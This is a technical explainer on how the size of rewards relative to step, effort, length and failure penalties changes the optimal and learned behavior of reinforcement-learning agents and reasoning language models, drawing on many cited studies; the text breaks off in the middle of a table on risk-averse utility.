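# How the Size of Reward Relative to Action Costs Shapes Agent Behavior

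## When the size of a reward can change behavior

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from numerical feedback which actions to take. The reward is the number that the training process assigns to an action or outcome. An episode is one run of the task, such as a game, a trip through a maze or an answer to a question, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. A policy is the rule, learned or designed, by which the agent chooses its actions. In the standard formulation, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible chance events. An agent is risk-neutral if it chooses by this average alone, regardless of how widely the returns vary around it.

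Actions usually carry a penalty, called an action cost. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly may subtract a point for every step, and the designer of a software agent may subtract points for each search or call to another program. *RetroAgent* (2026) describes a language model that plans chemical syntheses by working backward from a target molecule to available building blocks. The agent earns its main reward only for a complete route, and it loses 0.02 for every call to a prediction model beyond the twentieth, up to a limit of 0.3. The penalty reaches that limit at the 35th call, so later calls do not increase it.

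The reward-to-cost ratio is the size of the reward divided by the cost of the actions needed to get it. Making a reward larger changes this ratio unless the costs grow in the same proportion.

### Multiplying everything by the same number

Suppose a policy produces the rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T over an episode, with costs counted as negative rewards. Now multiply every one of them by the same positive number k. Because the expectation of a sum is linear,

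E[kr₁ + kr₂ + … + kr_T] = k · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

Common rescaling multiplies every reward and penalty by the same positive constant k. This multiplies every policy's expected return by k, so the optimal policy stays the same. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives essentially this proof. For example, a reward of 100 for success with a penalty of 1 per step sets the same problem as a reward of 1 with a penalty of 0.01 per step.

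Decision theorists reached a closely related result in the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, then a utility function can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The unit and zero of this function are conventions. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both. The gap between 20 and 40 degrees Celsius is twice the gap between 10 and 20, and it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

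A person's choices determine these ratios. We can assign utility 0 to the worse of two prizes and utility 1 to the better one. If someone is indifferent between a third prize for certain and a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the better prize and otherwise the worse, the third prize has utility 1/5. On any other scale, its utility is still a fifth of the way from that of the worse prize to that of the better.

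Step-by-step rewards can be changed in fewer ways than utilities of whole outcomes without changing the preferences they represent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adds a condition about how preferences behave when one more event precedes a history, and proves that preferences meeting all the conditions correspond to a reward for each step. That reward is unique up to a positive scale factor, so its unit is arbitrary. Its zero is fixed because a history in which nothing has happened must have utility 0. Adding the same amount to every step's reward can therefore change the goal being described.

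### Two goals at different distances

In a simple example, an agent can walk to a goal worth 4 that is 2 steps away or a goal worth 10 that is 7 steps away. Reaching either goal ends the episode. The agent can also stay put, which ends the episode immediately with a return of 0. Each step costs c, so the near goal yields a net return of 4 − 2c and the far goal yields 10 − 7c.

| Cost per step | Near goal | Far goal | Best choice |
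|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Far goal |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Near goal |
| 2.5 | −1 | −7.5 | Stay put |

The far goal offers 6 more reward for 5 more steps, so it is the better choice as long as a step costs less than 6/5, or 1.2. Between 1.2 and 2, the near goal is the better choice. Above 2, reaching even the near goal costs more than its reward, and the agent stays where it is. The far goal has the larger reward at every step cost, so an observer who sees the agent walk to the near goal would be wrong to conclude that it values that goal more.

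Suppose only the two goal rewards are multiplied by k, and the step cost c stays the same. The near goal then yields 4k − 2c = k(4 − 2c/k), and the far goal yields 10k − 7c = k(10 − 7c/k). The common factor k doesn't affect the choice, so the agent behaves exactly as if the goals had kept their original values and the step cost were c/k. With a step cost of 3, the agent stays where it is under the original rewards. It walks to the near goal if the rewards are doubled, which makes the effective step cost 1.5, and to the far goal if they are tripled, which makes it 1.

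A standard teaching example shows the same effect when movement is unreliable. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, puts a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. A move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. Gao then varies only the reward for entering an ordinary square:

- Below −1.6284, steps are so expensive that from the top row the robot heads for the −1 exit, because it is closer.
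- Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts some risk of slipping into the −1 exit.
- At −0.04 it prefers the longer, safer way around, although some risk remains.
- Between −0.0221 and 0 it takes no risk at all. In the square beside the bad exit it walks into a wall, over and over, until a slip carries it up or down.
- Above 0 it avoids both exits, since every further step pays.

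By the same argument as for the two goals, these thresholds also show what happens when the exit rewards change and the step charge stays fixed. If the charge stays at 0.04 and the exits double to +2 and −2, the best policy is the same as for a charge of 0.02 with the original exits, and the robot takes no risk. If the exits shrink to +0.02 and −0.02, the best policy is the same as for a charge of 2, and the robot takes the bad exit when it is nearer.

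Even specialists misjudge these trade-offs. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write rewards for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to stay fed for as many of its 200 time steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. One participant gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of the two needs met, and 1 for having both met. These rewards work when food and water are in adjacent corners. If the only change is a longer walk, with food and water in opposite corners, the policy that earns the most reward leaves the agent hungry but not thirsty. Of the participants, 53% submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. Most of them (83%) had set the numbers by ranking how good each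 situation was. The researchers identify this habit as the main cause of the errors, because an agent maximizes the total reward it accumulates.

### Adding a constant to every step

Adding a constant b to the reward for every step doesn't change the ranking of policies when every episode lasts exactly T steps, because each policy gains the same bT. But when the agent's choices determine how long the episode lasts, longer episodes collect the constant more often. A positive constant then encourages the agent to delay, and a negative one encourages it to finish early, whether or not it has done the task.

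In the two-goal example, adding b to the reward for each step reduces the step cost from c to c − b. If b is larger than c, the net reward for each step is positive, and an agent with no time limit does best by never reaching either goal.

The smallest test case comes from *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The best policy is to keep moving between the first two states until time runs out if every reward is +1, but to leave immediately if every reward is −1, even though the two versions differ only by a constant of 2 per step.

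The problem came up in practice in adversarial imitation learning, where a second network, the discriminator, scores how expert-like each of the agent's actions looks, and that score serves as the reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) pointed out that these methods implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Zero is the worst available reward under one popular reward formula, which gives only positive numbers, and the best under another, which gives only negative ones.

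Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated when a positive reward makes stalling better than finishing. Suppose the discriminator gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the finish, the agent can take the last expert action, collect R and stop, or it can alternate forever between a non-expert action and an expert one. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a future reward once for each step of delay. Stalling is then worth γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + …, which sums to γR/(1 − γ²). This exceeds R whenever γ is above about 0.618, and practitioners usually set γ close to 1. R cancels out of the comparison, so a smaller reward would not prevent stalling.

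The negative version of the reward produced the opposite error. In one experiment, Jena and colleagues froze the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step brought the same loss and carried no information about the expert. Agents in the simpler grids still learned to reach the goal, which looks like successful imitation, but they did so because reaching it was the only way to stop the losses. In grids with other ways to end the episode, such as stepping into lava or opening the wrong door, agents trained on negative rewards settled on worse policies.

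The early-quitting problem also occurs in simulated robotics. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes an inverted pendulum controller that could end the episode by leaving the permitted region. Doing so became a local optimum because it stopped costs from accumulating. The paper suggests penalizing termination or adding an "alive bonus" for every step that does not end the episode. Because the bonus is a constant added to each step, making it too large can encourage stalling.

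Some additions to the reward don't change which policies are best, even when episodes vary in length. Potential shaping assigns a number to each state and adds the discounted change in that number to the agent's reward at each step. Over an episode, the added rewards cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes a proof that potential shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount.

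Language models also control the length of their episodes, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, because in typical training an episode ends when the model emits a special end token. Adding a constant once to the score of each finished answer does not change how the answers rank, but adding a constant for each token (a word or piece of a word) would favor long answers if the constant is positive and short ones if it is negative.

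### What reward size is measured against

A larger reward can change behavior when something else in the system stays fixed, and there are three kinds of fixed quantity.

**Costs and penalties in the objective.** The objective can include the step cost c and penalties for failure, errors or side effects. *MAGE* (2026), a training method for language agents that play games and complete tasks, gives +10 for success, −10 for failure, a penalty of 0.5 for an invalid action and a length penalty that rises to at most 1. Because success and failure differ by 20 points, a risk-neutral agent would accept the full length penalty for any increase of more than 5 percentage points in its chance of succeeding rather than failing. With rewards of +1 and −1 and the same penalties, the increase would have to exceed 50 percentage points.

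**Curvature and regularization terms.** An agent may value reward along a curve, so that each extra unit counts for less. Suppose an agent gets no further benefit from reward beyond 100. Offered 10 for certain or a coin flip for 30, it does better on average with the coin flip. If both offers are multiplied by ten, it should take the certain 100, because the cap hasn't moved and winning the flip is also worth only 100 to it. Regularization terms act on the policy itself. Common ones are an entropy bonus, which rewards random choices, and a KL penalty, which penalizes moving a model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model. If rewards grow and these terms do not, the best policy becomes less random or moves further from the reference. Multiplying the bonus or penalty by the same factor as the rewards restores the original policy.

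The effect of a reward's size can depend on constants in the learning algorithm. The most familiar is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy or its value estimates. These constants aren't part of the task and don't change which policy is best, but they affect which policy the agent ends up with. Booth and colleagues suggested that a high learning rate combined with large rewards might keep an agent from settling within a fixed training time. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions at two learning rates, and the two resulting rankings of the reward functions had a correlation of only 0.11. One participant first tried the rewards −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100. With one standard algorithm, the agent was fed for about 138,000 time steps over the course of training under the first set and about 1,000 under the second. The proportions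 between the rewards also changed somewhat, so this case is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### The best policy, the learned policy and the offered reward

The effect of reward size therefore has to be worked out separately for optimal behavior and for the behavior that training finds. Optimal behavior follows from the objective by algebra, as in the two-goal example. The behavior that training finds also depends on the algorithm, how long it runs, and the situations the agent happens to meet. Many procedures also normalize rewards before learning from them, which can undo the scale a designer chose.

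*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two language agents trained from the same base model with identical settings, except that one faced an extra penalty weighted at 1/40 of the success reward. After 100 training steps, the agent with the penalty made about half as many invalid actions per episode beyond the first, averaging 4.65 against 9.87 on one set of test episodes and 5.09 against 10.12 on another. The comparison used only one agent of each kind, so it provides little evidence of how much the result would vary between runs.

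A stated reward is a payoff described in a model's prompt. It need not enter any training update, and the model's response depends on what earlier training taught it to do with such descriptions. A language model need not treat an offer of 100 points at a cost of 10 like an offer of 10 points at a cost of 1. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that commercial models change their behavior when rewards and costs are multiplied by the same factor.

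## Effort: when a task is worth its cost

The agent in the two-goal example chose among three fixed options. Many agents also choose how much effort to put into a task, for example how long to search, how fast to move or how many tokens of reasoning to write. More effort usually raises the chance of success, but each added unit tends to help less than the last. The best amount of effort depends on how the gain from each added unit compares with its cost.

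### The best amount of effort

Suppose that e units of effort succeed with probability 1 − exp(−ke). Here k measures how quickly effort pays off, so a harder task has a smaller k. Success earns a reward R, failure earns nothing, and each unit of effort costs c. The expected return is

R(1 − exp(−ke)) − ce.

At effort e, a little more effort raises the expected reward at a rate of kR·exp(−ke) per unit and costs c per unit. The agent should continue while the gain is larger than the cost and stop when the two are equal. Solving kR·exp(−ke) = c gives the best effort:

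e* = (1/k) ln(kR/c).

If kR is at most c, even the first bit of effort costs at least as much as it brings in, so the best effort is zero. R and c enter the formula only through their ratio, so common rescaling has no effect. With k = 0.5 and c = 1, the results are:

| Reward | Best effort | Chance of success | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 98% | 90.2 |

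The agent does nothing until the reward exceeds c/k, which is 2 in this example. Raising the reward from 0.5 to 1.9 has no visible effect, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent can't do the task. An agent that already has nearly everything it wants may also fall below the threshold, because success would add little.

Above the threshold, effort grows with the logarithm of the reward. Every doubling of the reward adds about 1.4 units of effort, whether the reward rises from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Raising the reward from 10 to 100 makes the agent work only 2.4 times as hard. The chance of failure at the optimal effort is c/(kR), so the same increase cuts it from 20% to 2%.

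The formula also shows how effort should vary with difficulty. The next table compares four tasks at two reward sizes, with the cost fixed at 1.

| Task | Effort for a reward of 10 | Effort for a reward of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (k = 2) | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Medium (k = 0.5) | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Hard (k = 0.2) | 3.5 | 15.0 |
| Very hard (k = 0.1) | 0 | 23.0 |

With a reward of 10, the agent puts in more effort as tasks get harder, up to a point, and then gives up. Effort peaks at the difficulty where the best policy succeeds about 63% of the time. Raising the reward moves this peak toward harder tasks, while raising the action cost moves it toward easier ones. As the cost rises, the agent therefore abandons the hardest tasks first.

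These results depend on the shape of the success curve. Suppose the medium task also needs 5 units of preparation before it has any chance of success. The agent should then do nothing until the reward reaches about 10.3, when its best effort jumps from zero to about 8.3 units. When a task has a minimum workable effort, a small change in the reward or the cost can produce a large change in behavior.

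### Speed as a form of effort

An agent can also spend effort by working faster. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modeled a rat that chooses both an action, such as pressing a lever for food, and the time τ it takes to complete it. Haste costs C/τ, where C is a constant, so halving the time doubles this cost. Slowness has a cost too, because the rat could have been earning food elsewhere in its routine. If it earns an average net reward of r per second, an action that lasts τ seconds costs it rτ in missed reward. On schedules that pay after a number of presses, the sum of the two costs is lowest at

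τ* = √(C/r).

The article's main text describes the best time as inversely proportional to the average reward rate, but the derivation in its appendix makes it inversely proportional to the square root of that rate. Under that derivation, a fourfold increase in the reward rate halves the best time.

The reward rate depends on how fast the rat works. In the simplest case, each press brings food worth U, net of any fixed cost, so the rate is (U − C/τ)/τ, which is highest at τ = 2C/U. With C = 1, the rat should take 2 seconds per press for food worth 1 and 1 second for food worth 2. Doubling the reward doubles the best speed, so unlike the response for a single task, speed doesn't level off as the reward grows. A rat can always collect more food by working faster, whereas the chance of succeeding at a single task cannot exceed 100%.

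The reward rate enters the formula for every action, including those that earn no food. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry rats do everything faster, even grooming. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so the rat loses more by grooming slowly.

Niv and colleagues also proposed that the background level of dopamine in part of the brain represents the average reward rate. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, hungry rats usually climbed a barrier to get four food pellets instead of taking one pellet without a climb. Rats with depleted dopamine preferred the single pellet. Niv and colleagues suggest that depletion weakened the learning signal from food. If four pellets had the effect of two, and one had the effect of half a pellet, the advantage of climbing would shrink from three pellets to one and a half, while the barrier stayed the same height.

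Tests in humans have given mixed support. The review *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants?* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when their average reward rate was higher, especially if they had taken L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), which tested healthy volunteers on two effort-based tasks, reports that dopamine's effect on speed did not depend on opportunity cost. The disagreement is about how the brain carries the signal, which does not affect the formula for the best speed.

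### Experiments with step and effort costs

A learning agent may make too little effort because action costs have made low effort optimal, or because training failed to find the optimal behavior. Raising the reward can fix the first problem but may not help with the second.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compared three reward functions for an agent that starts at one end of a 60-state corridor and has to reach a goal at the other. The first gave +1 for reaching the goal, the second gave −1 for each step, and the third did both. The best policy under all three is to walk straight to the goal. The agents learned it much faster with the step penalty than with the goal reward alone, and combining the two worked about as well as the penalty by itself.

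The difference comes from how the agent explores. It starts with an estimated value of zero for every action. Without a step penalty, those estimates stay at zero until the agent reaches the goal, so it explores at random. With the penalty, each action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it moves on to those. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, which found that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under a goal reward but only polynomially under a step penalty.

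They also searched for better rewards for the slippery grid that Gao used, which usually gives −0.04 per step. The search produced −0.0223 per step, +0.6119 for the good exit and −1 for the bad one. The best policy is the same under both sets of rewards, but the agent's preferred action matched it in 88,364 of 100,000 steps under the new rewards, compared with 83,666 under the usual ones.

Both kinds of failure appear in simulations of human arm movement. In *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm with 26 muscles to press whichever of four colored buttons matched a display. The reward could include a bonus for a correct press, a penalty for distance from the button and a penalty for muscular effort. When the bonus and distance penalty were both included, a large effort weight restricted the arm to the buttons nearest its starting position.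 At lower weights, it learned to press the other buttons too, one by one, until it could do the whole task. Very low weights made its performance inconsistent. The order in which the buttons were added may reflect a change in the optimal behavior, since distant buttons take more effort for the same bonus, but the researchers didn't calculate the optimum to confirm this.

Without the distance penalty, but with the bonus and the effort penalty still in place, the arm never started moving. The success rate was the same with bonuses of 1, 8 and 50. This looks like a failure of exploration. An arm that never presses the right button never receives the bonus, so the size of the bonus can't influence learning. If the effort penalty had simply outweighed the bonus, a fifty-fold increase in the bonus should have helped.

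*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that tunes another program while that program runs. The program tries to match a hidden string of n bits by testing variants of its best guess. In each round, the agent sets λ, which determines how many variants the program tests. The agent's reward is the number of newly matched bits minus the number of tests (roughly 2λ). Matching the whole string always brings the same total improvement, so the policy that needs the fewest tests has the highest undiscounted return.

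During training, the agents nevertheless drifted toward λ = 1, the smallest setting, in almost every situation. For strings of 300 bits, the best policies they found needed an average of 2,500 tests, compared with 1,725 for a near-optimal policy. Dividing the whole reward by n reduced the average to 2,078. Dividing every reward by the same number cannot change which policy is best, so at least part of the shortfall came from a failure to learn. Subtracting a further 5 per round from the original reward lowered the average more, to 1,835. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this improvement to exploration, which is much the same reason that step charges helped in the corridor.

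The optimum may also have contributed, because the agents discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per round. With this discounting, a cost of 2 per round adds up to at most 200, even if the program runs forever and performs thousands of tests. A slow, low-cost setting can therefore look better than it is by the researchers' own measure, and an extra cost per round counteracts this.

### Charging language models for reasoning

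The largest body of evidence on effort costs now comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. Their effort is easy to measure in tokens. If training rewards only correctness, a correct answer that takes 50 tokens gets the same reward as one that takes 2,000, so training doesn't directly encourage brevity. Developers who want shorter reasoning subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Penalizing searches and tool calls also raises the question of whether the new information they bring in is worth the penalty.

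*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) writes the objective as accuracy minus λ times length, where λ is the penalty per token. The best length is where one more token raises accuracy by exactly λ. If longer reasoning still helps, any positive penalty stops the model short of its highest accuracy. The paper proposes rewarding length until accuracy levels off and penalizing it only afterward. This schedule can help a model learn, but the best length in the final phase still depends on the final penalty.

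A very direct test appears in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026). The model was Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and the training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and scores them against one another. A correct answer earned 1 and every token cost 0.005, so 200 tokens cost as much as a correct answer was worth. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the results were:

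| Training step | Accuracy | Average tokens | Accuracy minus token charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

The last column is the reward calculated from the other two, leaving out a small KL penalty. It rises as accuracy falls. The model lost a third of its correct answers but earned more reward, because using 49 fewer tokens added 0.245 and the lost accuracy subtracted only 0.183. Training worked as it should, but the penalty per token was too large for anyone who cared about the answers.

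Length penalty coefficients are hard to compare across studies because many studies divide the length by a maximum before applying the penalty. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens, a coefficient of 0.3 is a penalty of 0.00003 per token, less than a hundredth of the penalty in the Llama experiment.

Moderate length penalties often shorten reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of the original reasoning was redundant. *DLER* (2025) gave zero reward to any answer that exceeded a fixed length. Combined with other changes to training, this shortened reasoning by up to 70% without reducing accuracy. The rule doesn't penalize tokens below the limit, so a model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy to shorten an answer that already fits. The result also suggests that some of the accuracy losses blamed on length penalties come from how models are trained with them.

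In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the size of the penalty. Their method records the shortest correct answer the model has produced for each training problem. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than that record, and less if it is longer. They tried four values for this lower reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME24 is a harder set from a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad.

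| Reward for a long correct answer | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |

At 0.7 the model became more accurate and used about half as many tokens on MATH-500. Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from the extra training itself, which the starting model had not had. Between 0.5 and 0.3, accuracy on both tests fell well below its starting level.

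With the value at 0, a long correct answer earns no more than a wrong one. *DLER* also treated answers over its limit this way, without the same damage, but its limit was fixed. In *ExpThink*, one lucky short answer permanently lowers the limit for that problem. In a training run that Bian and colleagues describe, the shortest correct answers averaged about 1,000 tokens after 55 steps, while the typical answer was still about 6,300 tokens long. A model that reasons at its usual length would then earn almost nothing, however accurate it is. The behavior that earns the most reward has therefore shifted toward short answers that are often wrong.

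### Whether effort still follows difficulty

According to the effort formula, a penalty on tokens should reduce accuracy most on hard problems, where the model needs many tokens to gain a little accuracy. The accuracy results mostly agree. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) compared penalty coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. On MATH-500, raising the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy to 86.5%. On the harder 2025 AIME exam (AIME25), each increase lowered accuracy, which fell from 24.9% at 0.2 to 23.1% at 0.5. That drop equals about half a question on a 30-question exam, so its direction is more informative than its size.

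*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding a static penalty for each reasoning step cut reasoning length by about half on MATH-500, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 83.7%. On AIME24, the same penalty cut length by 59%, and accuracy fell from 32.5% to 25.2%. The paper's adaptive penalty reduced AIME24 reasoning from 8,027 tokens to 4,915, while accuracy rose slightly, to 34.0%.

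Even under heavy length penalties, models continued to write more for harder problems. In the *ExpThink* experiment, the untrained model used 2.6 times as many tokens on AIME24 as on MATH-500. After training, the ratio rose to 3.8 when long correct answers earned a reward of 0.5, and to 4.8 when they earned none. One likely reason is that the method compares each answer with the record for the same problem, so hard problems have looser limits. The static penalty in *Stepwise Penalization* had no such adjustment, and the ratio was 2.6, compared with 3.1 without a penalty.

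None of these models gave up on hard problems as completely as they should have under the formula. On GSM-Hard, a more difficult version of GSM8K, the Llama model solved 8.1% of problems after training and used an average of 39.5 tokens. Under the training reward, it would have scored about −0.12 per problem, while a blank answer would have scored zero. But the researchers used GSM-Hard only for testing, so the model never received that feedback. It seems to have learned to reason more briefly in general, without learning which problems were no longer worth attempting.

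DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has built the logarithmic relationship into a commercial product. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that accepts an effort setting b from 1 to 100 in its instructions. During training, higher settings came with a lower charge per token:

c(b) = c₀ exp(−(b − b_min)/τ),

where c₀ is the charge at the lowest setting used in training, b_min, and τ controls how quickly the charge falls. Substituting this into the effort formula with a reward of 1 gives

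e* = (1/k) ln(k/c₀) + (b − b_min)/(kτ).

The exponential cancels the logarithm, so the best length increases linearly with the user's setting. It increases faster for harder problems, which have a smaller k.

The measurements fit this pattern reasonably well. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 made answers 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on eight reasoning tests. On AIME 2026, the average answer grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens, and accuracy reached 100%. On the much harder MathArena Apex, the average grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens, and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that the model already answered well, accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points. For coding agents, higher settings always produced more tokens, but accuracy sometimes stalled or dipped along the way.

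These tests vary the effort setting in the prompt, not the penalty itself. As *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* notes, the instruction may also change the model's strategy directly. The penalty also has a cap, like the one on prediction calls in *RetroAgent*. Once an answer reaches the cap, further tokens add no penalty, and the formula no longer applies. On a hard problem, a model may then do best either by stopping early or by accepting the full penalty and reasoning for as long as it helps.

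### When reasoning collapses

A length penalty sometimes triggers a collapse, in which reasoning keeps getting shorter and accuracy falls with it. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. A correct answer received a reward of 1 plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3. In some runs, the length of wrong answers also affected the reward, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens.

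| Weight on the length of wrong answers | Accuracy at step 600 | Tokens at step 600 | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first run) | 88.0% | 3,937 | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0 (second run) | 80.6% | 1,634 | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,598 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 83.8% | 1,823 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 87.6% | 2,912 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

The collapsed models were not maximizing their reward. Excluding a separate point for correct formatting, the original model received at least 0.877 per problem in every version. The most a collapsed model could receive is its final accuracy times 1.3, which is between 0.775 and 0.861. This calculation assumes that accuracy on the training problems was close to test accuracy. If it was, all four collapses were learning failures. The Llama model, by contrast, became less accurate because that increased its reward.

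Lee and colleagues trace the failure to group normalization, which can turn tiny differences in length into large updates when all the sampled answers are wrong. They conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers leads to collapse, even at a weight of 0.01. The table alone is weak support, because one of the two runs without such a penalty also collapsed, and the run with the largest weight lasted longer than the one with the smallest. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the penalty. Its stated formula penalizes short wrong answers most, while its explanation assumes that long ones lose the most. Still, in its wider comparison of 11 reward designs, collapses were concentrated among those that continuously penalized the length of wrong answers.

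Lee and colleagues' remedy is to give the brevity bonus only to correct answers, adjust the target length as the model improves, and reduce the pressure for brevity when accuracy drops. On MATH-500, this cut token use by 62% with accuracy close to the original.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes another cause of collapse. If the length penalty is large relative to the reward for a correct answer, a long correct answer earns almost nothing, and training stops favoring it over a wrong one. Once answers become shorter than the model needs to solve the problem, accuracy drops sharply, as in the earlier example of a task that requires preparation, where slightly less effort can remove any chance of success. The paper's reward adds the length term to a base of 1 for correct answers, so even long ones score well above wrong ones. It also penalizes each additional token less as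 answers get longer.

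## Risk-taking: penalties for failure relative to rewards for success

In the effort examples, an agent that failed lost only the cost of trying. Failure can also carry its own penalty, which an agent can sometimes avoid by declining the task. The larger the penalty relative to the reward, the more likely success must be before the agent should try.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a language model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses λ for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining, which means replying "I don't know". If its answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward for answering is

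q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so a risk-neutral model should answer when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold, which is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and about 82% for λ = 4.5. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analyzed recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. In Chow's version, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, and the system should reject when its chance of error exceeds c. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that the losses in the two versions differ only by a constant factor, with c = 1/(1 + λ), so a penalty of λ = 3 corresponds to a rejection loss of 0.25.

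A designer can also start from the threshold t and choose the penalty to match, which gives λ = t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state such a threshold in their instructions. The matching penalties are 1 for 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper lists 2 for 75%, but a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.)

More generally, let a correct answer earn R and an abstention earn a. The model should then answer when

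q > (λ + a)/(λ + R).

If the penalty for a wrong answer stays at 3 and abstaining earns nothing, raising the reward R for a correct answer from 1 to 3 lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 50%, and raising it to 9 lowers the threshold to 25%. With R at 9, a model should answer even if it expects to be wrong seven times out of ten. Rewarding abstention raises the threshold. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, the threshold is t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave open models this scoring rule in their prompts and found that they barely responded to t.

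Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses rewards of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where τ is the threshold. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. These are the rewards for λ = 5.67 (1 for a correct answer and −5.67 for a wrong one) multiplied by 0.15.

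### When the overall scale changes risk-taking

Chow's rule assumes a risk-neutral agent. If an agent's utility is a nonlinear function of reward, multiplying all rewards and penalties by the same number can make the agent more or less cautious.

A common example is exponential utility, u(x) = 1 − exp(−αx), where a larger risk coefficient α means more caution. Consider an even chance of R or nothing. With α = 1, the agent would trade this gamble for a certain payment of

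−ln((1 + exp(−R))/2).

A risk-neutral agent would ask for half of R. The table compares this payment at three scales. It also shows how confident the exponential agent must be to answer a question worth R if right and −R if wrong. That threshold is 1/(1 + exp(−R)).

| R | Certain payment equal to the gamble | As a share of R | Confidence needed to answer |
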